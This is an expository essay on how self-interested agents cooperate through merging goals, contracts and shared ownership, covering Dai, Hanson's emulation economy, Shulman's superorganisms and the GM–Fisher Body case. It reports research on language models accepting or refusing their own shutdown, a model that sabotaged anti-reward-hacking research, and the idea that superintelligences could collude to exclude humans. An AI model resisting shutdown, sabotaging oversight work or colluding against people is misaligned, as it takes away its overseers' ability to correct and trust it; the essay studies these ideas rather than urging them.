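# Contracts and shared ownership as substitutes for merging goals among self-interested agents

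## Self-regarding goals, merged goals and the problem of keeping agreements

In economics and the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve some result, such as a person, a company, a state or a computer program. Agents with different goals can lose a good deal by fighting, duplicating work and missing out on projects they could only finish together. One remedy is to merge by handing everything they own to a single successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals. People cannot do this, so they have relied on property, contracts, companies, shares and the prospect of future business, which leave each party with its own goals. How well these older arrangements can substitute for a merger depends on what the agents want and on what stops them from breaking their word.

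### Two copies and one computer

Economists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for the states the agent prefers. Suppose an engineer makes an exact copy of a program and runs the two programs, A and B, next to one spare computer. Both contain the goal "I have the computer." A's utility function assigns 1 to every state in which A has the computer and 0 to the rest, while B's assigns 1 to the states in which B has it and 0 to the rest. The code is identical, but the utility functions conflict because "I" refers to A in one program and B in the other. If the goal were instead for the computer to calculate the digits of pi, A and B would have the same utility function, and neither would have a preference about which of them ran the computer.

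Philosophers call words like "I" and "now" indexicals because what they refer to depends on who uses them and when. A self-regarding (or indexical) goal refers to its holder in this way, but it need not be greedy. Two parents who each want the last open place at a school for their own child have the same goal in this sense, even though they are competing with each other.

### One successor for two agents

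The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a short message to a mailing list, compared two ways for a pair of AIs to cooperate. They can trade, as companies do. Or they can create a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions, and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If u_A and u_B are the original utility functions, the successor maximises

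U = w·u_A + (1 − w)·u_B,

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on A's goal.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a reason to merge goals by adding them. In the version that *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) presents, any compromise goal that respects the parties' unanimous preferences must be a weighted sum of their utility functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the parties still have to bargain over them. It also assumes that they hold the same beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers two players who build a machine to act for both, and shows that when their beliefs differ, a fixed weighted sum can lead to a plan when both would prefer another.

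Dai's case for merging compares its costs with those of trading. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other does not. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when someone acts for another whose interests differ. Managers and staff still have their own aims after the merger, so somebody has to monitor them for as long as the company lasts. Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without agency costs. Each would need to check only once, while the successor was being built, that it would pursue the agreed mixture of their goals. He thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily, step by step, into a single agent.

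He extended the argument to minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could adopt one combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify that each had done so. That process may stop at two large groups, because no third party would be left to vouch for either.

Dai later argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. He was arguing against the economist Robin Hanson's hope that humans and machines would live under the same law. Others have taken up the idea of merging under the name *Value handshakes*, which two superintelligences might prefer both to war and to a treaty that splits the universe in half.

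The weak point of merging is its reliance on a single inspection of the successor. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine, and compares reading another AI's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. If nobody can tell what the successor will pursue, the inspection is of little use as a replacement for years of monitoring. A contract requires less, since each party only has to observe what the other did. Dai (2008) raised a different doubt within two months of his first message, giving examples in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* of mergers that rational agents would refuse.

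### Why a self-regarding agent might decline

Copy A wants A to have the computer. After a merger, a third agent has it, and A permanently depends on that agent's choices, with no assets left to bargain with. If A wants to be the one holding the computer, the merger defeats that goal as soon as it takes effect.

It is unclear what a program should count as itself. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put language models into a simulated economy where each running instance pays 10 credits a round for upkeep and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if this gave another instance 10,000 credits and the prompt described that instance as the model's "continuation". When the prompt said "fork" instead but was otherwise identical, the model almost never accepted, though in ordinary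 trades it still valued a fork's credits as highly as its own. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every counterparty's credits as highly as its own, and would let itself shut down to keep the other running. Perrault and Wilder stress that framing the task differently can change such behaviour dramatically. Their results are better evidence that small changes in wording can alter what a model treats as itself than that any model is consistently selfish or generous.

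Researchers also disagree about whether training will produce self-regarding AIs. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes systems that might come to want high reward on the current task, or to be deployed regardless of reward. These goals would be self-regarding if each instance cared about its own reward or its own deployment. Alex Meinke doubts that the goals will take this form. As mild evidence, he cites a model that learned to value reward and then sabotaged research on preventing reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) to benefit its future instances.

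Some writers think that a self-regarding goal need not refer to "I". In *Where do selfish values come from?* Dai listed three ways to build a selfish agent. The first values only what the agent perceives. The second has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent. The third begins by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anybody who has not observed the same thing. The second design is impersonal, so a successor could adopt the goal "that the program answering to this description have the computer" as easily as the original could. Vladimir Nesov made much the same point in reply, that an agent can care about one particular individual without being that individual. If the two agents were exact copies, the description would need to mention something besides the code, such as a location or a serial number, to fit only one of them.

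Philosophers disagree about whether the translation loses anything. Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that some indexicals are essential, and recalls that Hector-Neri Castañeda called "I" and "now" essential because no other expressions can define them. *Impersonal Intentions* argues that at least some intentions are not about the agent who has them.

Another argument is that a clever egoist would give up its egoism. Dai's example is an egoist about to be copied, who knows that one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist prefers that the copy choose the 2. Afterwards the copy with the choice, also an egoist, takes the 1. So the egoist has a reason to rewrite its goals before it is copied. Dai's 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (UDT is "updateless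 decision theory", his own proposal) still lists this instability among the open problems. One commenter replied that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and that not doing so is a failure of rationality. This has some force for copies, which could have settled the matter when they were one agent, but two companies or two people were never one agent. We therefore assume that the parties' goals stay self-regarding and that nobody restates them.

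### A promise that changes nothing

Let the two copies agree to divide the computer's hours. To cooperate is to keep to one's own hours, and to defect is to run jobs in the other's hours as well. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs, with A's first, are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* names the four payoffs: the reward for joint cooperation (here 3), the punishment for joint defection (1), the temptation of the lone defector (5) and the "sucker" payoff of the lone cooperator (0). A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), and the same holds for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. According to the encyclopedia,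 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues play a hundred rounds of a game with this structure in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later came up with the story about prisoners that gave it its name. In the encyclopedia's version the numbers only rank the outcomes. Here they stand for amounts, say thousands of pounds, so they can be added up, reduced by a fine or partly paid to the other side.

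Suppose the copies can talk first and both promise to cooperate. Each prefers the promised 3 to the 1 it expects otherwise. But the promise doesn't change the payoffs, so A faces the same choice as before. B knows this, and A knows that B does. Taking turns would not help either. If A went first and cooperated, B would defect to get the 5, so A would foresee this and defect. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because at least one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now.

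Political scientists have used the idea to explain wars. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) argues that under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both states would prefer to a costly fight, and that rational leaders can fail to reach it for only two reasons. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, with a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit credibly to the bargain. Powell (2006) cautioned that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label if the cases share only the states' inability to bind themselves, and asked for specific mechanisms that recur from case to case. In the dilemma, the mechanism is that breaking the promise yields 2 more than keeping it and the victim cannot respond. Elsewhere the temptation appears only later, once one side has spent money it cannot recover or has grown much stronger than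 its partner.

What each side will accept depends on its outside option, meaning what it gets if it makes no agreement or leaves one. Each copy's outside option is 1. Suppose A finds another machine that it can use alone, worth 3.5 to it. An even split would give A only 3, though the two still produce 6 together against 4.5 apart. B can keep A in the arrangement with a side payment of at least 0.5, and B would be better off alone only if the payment exceeded 2. A good outside option therefore gets an agent a larger share and makes its threat to leave believable.

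Enforcement changes the payoffs directly, for example through a court that fines any copy that defects. A fine above 2 brings the temptation payoff below 3 and the joint defection payoff below 0, so each copy does better by cooperating whatever the other does. If the court catches only half of all defections, the fine has to exceed 4 to have the same effect on average. The court also costs money to run, and neither copy would pay more than 2 for it, because mutual cooperation is worth only 2 more to each than joint defection. This assumes that the enforcer has the power to collect fines and that there is a way to see who used which hours.

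A merger needs no court to enforce it, because no second player remains who could cheat. The successor puts weight w on A's payoff and 1 − w on B's. If both copies continue and receive what the successor assigns them, it values joint cooperation at 3w + 3(1 − w) = 3 and the outcome in which A alone defects at 5w, so it prefers the second when w exceeds 0.6. At a weight of 0.7, it would give A 5 and B nothing. B would never have agreed to that, because its outside option is worth 1. By symmetry, the successor picks joint cooperation only if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. The copies would still have to agree on a weight in that range and then give up the computer.

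Agents that want to remain separate need another way to make cooperation more rewarding than cheating. People have mostly used enforceable contracts, ownership of the assets the work depends on, shares in a common venture, and repeated dealing.

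## Robin Hanson's economy of brain emulations: clans, firms and property law

Robin Hanson gives the fullest account of copies living together under property and contract. He is the economist whose hope for a law shared by humans and machines Dai disputed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) supposes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. He calls the model an em, short for emulation. An em has the memories, skills and temperament of the person it came from, and anyone with blank hardware can copy it in full. Hanson then applies standard economics to a world where ems do nearly all the work.

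In a passage that Anders Sandberg quotes in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but expects it to be a useful guide to at least 30% of the futures in which his key assumptions hold. One of his forecasts already looks wrong. He thought other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, but they now do a good deal of skilled office work, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

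The scenario is useful here because its agents can't merge. Hanson's 2012 conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, treated an em as a sealed box. You can run it, leave it off or copy it, but you can't take out a part or recombine two copies that have diverged. The book allows a few small tweaks and mentions merging minds only as a variation on its main story. Two rival ems therefore can't build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals, so they have to find some other way of dealing with each other.

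### Cheap copies, low wages and short lives

A brain emulation, or em, can be copied in the time it takes to move a large file, whereas a human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. Employers will keep ordering copies as long as an em earns more than its hardware costs to rent, and each copy pushes wages down. Hanson estimates that almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the hardware cost once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. An em that can't pay its rent stops running, although it may be able to afford to retire at a slower speed. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so an em that retires at a thousandth of its old speed needs only about a thousandth of its old income.

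Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, do most of the work. A spur splits off at the start of a working day, does a job that often takes an hour of its own time, and then ends or retires. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the worker who continues learns nothing from the job. In the 2012 talk, Hanson imagined a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does two hours of plumbing, and then all but one end. If the survivor has another 14 waking hours to himself, he remembers a life of leisure, though the thousand copies together spent 2,000 of their 2,014 waking hours at work.

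A new copy remembers everything up to the moment of copying, but from then on it has its own experiences and, if its goals are self-regarding, its own interests. The other 999 plumbers may therefore resist being ended. Hanson told Michael Cerullo, in *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book*, that an em could think of a spur as someone might think of an evening at a party after taking a drug that erases the memory of it. The person forgets the evening but doesn't die. He added that people can choose within wide limits what to count as "me", and that competition will favour those who choose productively. This is plausible for ems whom employers pick out of billions of people, but it relies heavily on selection, since a spur that stops seeing its end this way has an obvious reason to stay alive.

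### What a clan does for its members

All the emulations ("ems") copied from one person form a clan. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name such as "John". Ems trust their clan more than people today trust their families or even an identical twin, so he concludes that clans will borrow, accept liability, bargain over wages, shop and take part in politics as units.

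Suppose it costs 1,000,000 to train one John as a surgeon. A John living near subsistence could never borrow that much, but a clan that makes 100,000 copies of the trained surgeon recovers the money by charging each copy 10. The clan also has to be liable for the harm its spurs cause, because a spur lasts an hour and owns nothing. If a spur floods a customer's kitchen, the customer needs somebody to sue who will still exist the next day.

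The clan acts as a union in wage bargaining. Suppose a John produces 130 an hour, a worker from the next best clan produces 120, and hardware rents for 100. If the Johns compete with each other, they bid their wage down to 100. If they bargain together, they can get up to 110, because an employer who pays a John 110 keeps a surplus of 20, the same as from hiring the other clan at 100. The Johns can't get more unless the rival clans bargain alongside them. The clan's power therefore depends on how much more productive it is than its rivals, and with hundreds of clans competing, that lead may be small.

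These arrangements leave each John with his own goals, and the clan has to work to stay united. Hanson expects clans to avoid having members compete or argue, and to limit how often they meet face to face. Copies have an advantage in choosing leaders, because personalities that are bad at governing themselves will tend to lose out.

### Why clans still work for firms

Hanson thinks firms will survive, and will grow larger than firms today, even though copies trust each other enough that a clan might be expected to run whole industries alone. Work teams do better with varied information and styles of thinking, and copies of one person all share the same style. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, an em team may draw members from several clans, and a firm can copy a whole successful team as often as needed. The members begin together and end or retire together,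 so nobody loses their friends. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), Hanson adds that ems will base their identity less on their individual personality and more on their team, which gives them a loyalty to the firm that can counter their loyalty to the clan.

Firms also get better at coordinating. In the talk, Hanson drew a company of 341 people in which each manager has four subordinates. The top three layers contain 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 managers, who spend most of their time in meetings. An em company could replace them with a single manager running 21 times as fast, who would need fewer meetings. The hardware would cost about the same because cost rises in proportion to speed.

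A clan and a firm still want different things. The clan knows exactly how its members think, and could teach them all to score well on the firm's evaluations without doing useful work. Hanson names two remedies: the clan's reputation and its purchase of a stake in the firm.

Reputation discourages cheating because a clan has much to lose. If a million Johns each earn 2 a day above their hardware costs, and news of cheating lets employers cut that margin by even 1%, the clan loses 20,000 a day. A lone worker who cheated would risk only his own 2 a day. A stake in the firm works more directly, by making the clan pay part of the damage. Suppose the Johns could gain 100 by gaming their evaluations, at a cost to the firm of 600. With a 10% stake they would lose 60 on their shares and still gain 40 overall, but with a 20% stake they would lose 120 and end up 20 worse off than if they had worked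 honestly. Hanson argues that the resulting trust lets firms house the workers on their own premises and adopt distinctive ways of working.

Both remedies assume that the clan can control its members. A spur with half an hour to live may not care what happens to John's reputation next year, so the clan would have to catch it. In *Rules*, the book's chapter on law, Hanson suggests that a court could consult an archived copy of an em from just before an incident to learn what the em knew and intended. A police spur could also search private files and then end, reporting nothing unless it found a violation.

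### Nepotism and shifting coalitions

Trust within a clan can harm outsiders. If a copy of John runs the hiring department, he may prefer other copies of John, whom he knows far better than he knows the other applicants. Hanson considers clan nepotism a worse problem than family nepotism is today. He expects it to spoil even professional advice, since an expert's opinion is of little use if it favours the expert's own copies.

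Hanson's blog post *Cooperate or Specialize* offers some historical support for his view. He points out that farming societies relied heavily on family clans, whose members had strong reasons to cooperate. Industrial economies had to suppress those clans so that people would move to cities, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. He expects em firms and cities likewise to avoid relying too much on any one clan. He also makes the broader claim that prisoner's-dilemma failures are a tiny fraction of what goes wrong in a modern economy. If so, fully merging goals would solve a smaller problem than its supporters suppose, and might make people less flexible. But the historical comparison shows only that societies gave up one kind of cooperation when it got in the way of specialisation. Whether copies would face the same trade-off depends on how much they have to specialise.

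Clans also form alliances. Hanson thinks that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities, with heavy lobbying spending and constant policy changes. To see why such coalitions shift, suppose three clans of equal size, John, Mary and Ravi, divide 90 units of money by majority vote. John and Mary agree to take 45 each and leave Ravi with nothing. Ravi can then offer Mary 50 and keep 40. John, now left with nothing, can in turn offer Ravi 50. Some pair of clans can always do better than the current division, so no agreement lasts unless something outside the vote holds it in place.

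Giving each emulation one vote makes matters worse, because a clan could win an election by running many very slow, cheap copies on polling day. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, which ties them to a clan's spending on hardware, but a city would have to monitor everyone closely to make this work. He would also take some decisions out of politics, for example by using combinatorial auctions. Bidders state what they would pay for different bundles of land and services, and the auction picks the best allocation without a committee that coalitions could lobby. Hanson sees today's rules against hearsay and against statistical inferences about groups as partly a way to keep coalitions from influencing legal decisions, and he thinks emulation courts will have to do more to prevent such influence.

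### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that competition would push copies well beyond this stage. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready, for whatever reason, to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Some might believe that they survive in their copies, as many readers of the philosopher Derek Parfit do. Others might be like a soldier willing to die for her country a hundred million times.

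Hanson describes how to produce loyal emulations. Engineers save an emulation's state, run copies of it, and put the copies through long psychological tests and staged situations while watching the software directly. When they find a reliably loyal state, they can make any number of copies from it. They delete each copy after it has worked for a short time, before experience can change its values, and start a fresh one from the same saved state.

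The same procedure raises output. A worker's productivity varies a lot over a day, so a group can save the worker at their most productive hour and use only copies from that hour. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that are short enough. The group can also teach thousands of copies of the same student in different ways, keep the copy that learned most and delete the rest. Self-concerned emulations would rather escape than take part. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for the machines they all run on.

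Shulman also describes how a selfish person might start a superorganism. If A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both, A does best if B and C care equally about each other. For the same reason, Dai's egoist wanted to change its goals before being copied.

He then imagines a war between two powers, each of which can destroy the other completely by striking first, though the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A 90% chance of death would deter citizens who care about themselves. To a superorganism, the loss would be no worse than ordinary deletion and replacement, since it could use the spoils to buy new hardware and rebuild its numbers. Growing back from a tenth of its size takes a little over three doublings, or about ten weeks if the economy doubles every three weeks, as it might in this kind of world.

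### Do contracts secure most of the gains?

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that people have long coordinated through property, contracts and trade, and that the same means can easily achieve most of the gains Shulman describes. Farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land faced starvation, which gave them a reason to work without anyone first making them loyal to the village. Ems can go further, because an em can agree before it is copied that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay.

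These terms have a weakness familiar from the prisoner's dilemma, because the em signs before the copy that has to stop exists, and that copy may later prefer to break the deal. Enforcement is unusually easy, though, because the copy runs on rented hardware that the landlord can turn off. The copy has almost no alternative to complying unless it can steal a machine or hide on one. Hanson's case therefore relies on computer security at least as much as on contract law. He replies that ems must protect themselves against theft and enslavement by other clans anyway, so applying the same rules among copies of one person takes little extra effort.

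Hanson also thinks that shared values take a lot of effort to maintain. Species and human organisations enforce loyalty within a body or a team, but much less across a nation. Values may not be stored separately from the rest of a mind in a form that engineers can copy to another. Parts of a large system that adapt to different local conditions may come to want different things, and somebody has to find and correct the differences. A group that keeps returning to one saved state also gives up specialists. The copy that is best on average may be worse at every job than a colleague who has spent years on it, and there may be no way to combine what they have all learned.

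The disagreement comes down to a comparison of costs. Let G be the extra output per worker when copies accept deletion whenever it pays, and let k be the fraction of G that contracts can secure. Let V be the cost per worker of keeping values shared, including the loss of specialists, and E the cost of enforcing contracts. The superorganism can outbid a contracting clan only if G − V is greater than kG − E, which is the same as

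(1 − k)·G > V − E.

With G = 40 and k = 0.9, the left side is 4, so a superorganism that has to spend 5 more per worker on loyalty than its rival spends on courts loses, even though self-sacrifice is worth 40. Neither Shulman nor Hanson estimates V or E.

Hanson's argument is stronger for long jobs than for short ones. Engineers need to test a saved state only once, so the effort per copy is tiny if they make a billion copies, and drift isn't a problem for a copy that lasts an hour. By Hanson's own account, spurs do most of the work and already accept their endings calmly, so a good part of his economy comes close to meeting Shulman's definition. But an em that spends decades learning a trade can't go back to an old saved state without losing what it learned, so contracts suit it better. Hanson concedes part of this in a note added to his post, which says that all the workers on some range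 of tasks will be copies of one highly trained em and will find it easier to agree on values. He sees no reason for this to spread to whole civilisations.

Contracts look weakest in protecting intellectual property. A company that spends a fortune improving an emulation needs to stop customers from running extra copies without paying. Patent law can punish piracy, but Shulman expects the temptation to be far greater than for software today, because labour would be most of what a business pays for. A loyal copy can refuse to work for a pirate, but a self-interested one might welcome the chance to exist. Hanson appeals to ordinary property rights but doesn't say how courts would find copies that willingly work for pirates.

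The war example is less persuasive than it first looks. Ems can archive themselves every few minutes of their own time. A citizen who counts a restored backup as himself doesn't face a 90% chance of death if his backup is stored safely and he trusts his government to restore it. He can be entirely selfish and still support the attack. A broad view of survival removes the deterrent, together with a promise that the state might not keep. A citizen who identifies only with the copy now running would still object, and no contract could compensate him after his death. The attack would also be strategically risky, because the attacker would spend ten weeks recovering from a tenth of its former strength, giving any third power an excellent opportunity to strike.

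Shulman's superorganisms don't all share the same aims, so he proposes a treaty to keep them from fighting. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams that monitor everyone for violations. The teams could send only short, public messages, and each member would have its own way to raise the alarm. Frequent resets to a saved state would stop members from taking secrets back to their superorganisms. At this stage, the arrangement works like any treaty between parties with different goals, but with better inspectors. Shulman thinks scaling up such teams could unite many superorganisms into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to control competition worldwide.

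### Law or shared values

Hanson makes the general case for law in his blog post "Prefer Law to Values". In a passage that Dai quotes in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Hanson compares humans among far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have little to sell, so they mostly care whether the locals respect their property. Robots that used the same law to keep the peace among themselves would find it awkward to suspend it for humans alone. In his talk, Hanson observed that we could kill today's retirees and take their savings, but that we don't, partly because that would threaten the institutions everybody else depends on.

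One reply to Hanson's post accepted this for self-regarding values, which give two people who share them no reason to help each other. But people who want AI to share human values usually want a machine that wants them to do well, and in principle such a machine would be better than any trading partner. It is hard to tell whether a machine has such values. An inspector can find out whether a company gave its staff toilet breaks, but can hardly establish that its policy on breaks was the best one by some agreed set of values. The reply therefore agreed with Hanson's preference for rules in most cases, but made an exception for a first AI so powerful that only its programmer has any influence over it.

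Dai expected merging AIs to do without law among themselves, so he concluded that trying to preserve today's legal institutions for the sake of human retirees would likely be futile. He also thought that AIs kept under control might lose to competitors that can merge, since an AI that lets its owner shut it down or rewrite it apparently can't merge with one that doesn't.

In a later passage quoted in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, Hanson still calls it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system. A commenter replied by citing AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that twenty superintelligences with different utility functions would cooperate with each other and exclude humanity, because humans can't reason reliably about their code. This is a more serious problem for Hanson than merging. The twenty could keep their separate goals and their contracts, but humans would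 still have no protection if those contracts excluded them. Hanson's retirees are safe only as long as they are protected by the same courts the workers use.

### One owner, many copies

Dai's other reply, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (June 2019), requires neither mergers nor explicit utility functions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) In it, he asks what limits the size of a company. Large companies spread their fixed costs over more sales and save on dealings with each other. Suppose one monopoly makes engines and another puts them in cars, neither has any production costs of its own, and buyers will take Q cars at a price of 100 − Q. Acting separately, the engine maker charges 50, the car maker adds its own margin, and they sell 25 cars at 75 each for a total profit of 1,875. As one company, they would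 sell 50 cars at 50 each, which would lower the price for buyers and raise total profit to 2,500.

Companies stop growing because the difficulty of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees hide information, compete for promotion and need supervision. Dai's answer is to staff the company with copies of an AGI that all want what the chief executive wants. He thinks this would remove almost all of the internal inefficiency caused by differing values, and he sees no efficiency reason why one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. A country could nationalise everything, have copies loyal to its leader run it, and outcompete the countries that refused to do the same.

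In this arrangement, rivals don't have to agree on a combined goal, because the owner buys them out or takes their assets and remains as self-interested as before. The main objection, found in Hanson's reply to Shulman, is that agents with identical values can still coordinate poorly. A loyal copy in a factory has no motive to lie to headquarters, but it still has to report what it knows, and headquarters has to find time to deal with the report. Copies that learn different jobs may also grow less alike. Dai's argument is most convincing for costs that come from conflicts of interest, and nobody knows what share of total costs these are.

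It also assumes that copies will stay loyal to somebody else. Scott Alexander, whose review Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, expects businesses to drug and alter ems until they are mere cogs. *Superintelligence 18*, summarizing Bostrom's views, mentions a milder way to get the same result, in which owners select AI minds that like serving them. Either would remove the self-regarding goals that make contracts necessary. Hanson doubts that anyone could alter ems so thoroughly, because brains are too complicated to redesign. Developers have more control over an AI, whose behaviour they shape from the start, but perhaps not enough. Changing a single word in the prompt changed how Perrault and Wilder's language models treated another instance.

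Ten years after Hanson's book, the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) still describes a world of many AIs as underexplored. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls the idea of a single titanic mind almost certainly wrong, and compares the development of AI to earlier major transitions in evolution. The comparison also gives some support to Shulman, who mentions multicellular life alongside emulation superorganisms as something whose evolution depends on the benefits of cooperation. When single cells joined to form animals, most of them gave up reproducing on their own and came to live and die for the body, though there are still many animals and they compete with one another.

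## General Motors and Fisher Body: incomplete contracts and who owns the assets

Hanson's ems rely on contracts, while Dai's giant company of loyal copies would need few. In his 1937 essay *The Nature of the Firm*, the British economist Ronald Coase asked why people organise some work through markets and some inside companies. He answered that using a market is costly, because buyers have to find sellers, agree on terms and check that the sellers keep to them. A company grows as long as it can organise one more task under its own management for less than these transaction costs.

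Contracts are especially costly when it's hard to specify in advance what each side should do. An incomplete contract leaves out some circumstances or has terms that a court can't check. Suppose a supplier spends 100 on dies that stamp body panels for one customer's cars, and could sell them for only 10 as scrap. The customer has talked of paying 110, but the contract leaves it free to cut its orders. Once the dies exist, the customer can offer 20 instead, and the supplier does better to accept than to scrap them. Economists use the term hold-up for demanding better terms from a partner after the partner has made an investment that is worth little elsewhere. A supplier that expects this won't buy the dies, even though both sides would gain from them.

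Coase described the danger of hold-up in a letter of March 1932, while he was touring American factories as a student. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) recalls that the businessmen he met were not worried about it. A customer could, for example, buy the special equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. He came to think that companies seldom need to buy their suppliers to avoid hold-up. The standard counterexample is the purchase of Fisher Body by General Motors (GM), whose car bodies it made. Langlois (2018), in *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics*, counts at least five papers attacking the usual account of this purchase in 2000 alone.

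### The agreement of 1919

Six brothers ran Fisher Body, the industry's largest maker of car bodies. Only about 10% of new cars in 1919 had closed bodies, but GM's managers feared that Ford was about to put them on its cheap Model T. They tried to hire four of the brothers, who refused to split up. In September GM instead agreed to buy 300,000 new Fisher Body shares at $92 each, which gave it 60% of the company for $27.6 million.

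General Motors' shares did not give it control of Fisher Body. For five years, four trustees, two from each side, had to agree unanimously on how to vote the shares. Each side also named seven of the fourteen directors. The Fisher brothers signed employment contracts for the same five years.

In a separate ten-year supply contract, GM promised to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher Body at cost plus 17.6%. Fisher Body promised not to charge GM more than it charged others for similar bodies. The promise to buy protected Fisher Body's investment in dies and plants, while the price formula protected GM from a supplier it could no longer easily leave. Fisher Body could still sell to other carmakers, and GM could go elsewhere if Fisher Body failed to meet its orders. *The holdup game* (Brooks, 2020) points out that the contract had no express terms on where Fisher Body should build new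 plants or who should pay for them.

Demand then grew far faster than either side had expected. Closed cars rose from 24% of industry sales in 1923 to 72% in 1926, and GM's output rose 42% in 1925 and 48% in 1926. GM wanted a large new body plant next to its Buick factory in Flint, Michigan. The brothers preferred to expand in Detroit, 57 miles away, where they also had other customers. In 1926 GM bought the remaining 40% of Fisher Body with its own shares. The Flint plant opened that November, and the Detroit plant closed in 1927.

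### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) made GM's purchase of Fisher Body the textbook case of hold-up. In their account, Fisher Body exploited the price formula once GM was tied to it. Benjamin Klein later wrote that every $100 Fisher Body wasted on labour or transport added $17.60 to its profit, so it had a reason to use too many workers and too few machines, and to build its plants far from GM's. By 1924 GM found the relationship intolerable and began negotiating to buy the rest of the company.

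Much of this didn't happen. Coase and his research assistant, Brooks, checked the plants' locations and found that Fisher Body had generally built them beside GM's. There is also no evidence of deliberately wasteful production, and the contract required the most modern and economical methods. *The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) likewise concludes that the two companies' dealings before 1926 showed trust, not opportunism.

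Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, finds other reasons for the purchase. GM wanted to keep the Fisher brothers, whose employment contracts had run out in 1924. It wanted to design bodies and chassis together because styling had become important to sales. It also wanted to stop Fisher Body from serving GM's rivals. In 1925, Chevrolet was cutting production for lack of bodies while Fisher Body was enlarging a plant for Chrysler.

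Klein's reply, *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000), moved the date of the hold-up to 1925. His list shows that 12 of the 14 assembly plants Fisher Body added between 1919 and 1924 were near GM factories, and he agrees that the contract worked well in those years. But then the Fisher brothers refused to build a plant at Flint. They could keep shipping Buick bodies from Detroit and charge GM the transport cost plus 17.6%, and GM was tied to them for another four years. Klein thinks this strengthened their bargaining position and that GM paid them off through the price of their shares. Alfred Sloan, GM's president, later testified that buying the last 40% of Fisher Body had been "a must".

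The brothers had some incentive to act this way. Freeland argues that they had little, because from 1924 their bonuses depended on GM's success. Klein answers that they owned about 20% of Fisher Body but only about 1.6% of GM. On those figures, overcharging GM by $100 would have raised the value of their Fisher Body stake by $20. GM owned 60% of Fisher Body, so its net loss would have been $40, which would have cost the brothers 64 cents.

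Having this incentive doesn't prove that the brothers acted on it, though, and they also had ordinary reasons to refuse to build at Flint. A plant there would have been of little use to their Detroit customers, and the contract protecting it would expire in 1929. Fisher Body's minority shareholders could also object if the company spent their money for GM's benefit. Klein accepts that the brothers were right to want a longer commitment before building, but he objects that they used the existing contract to bargain for it.

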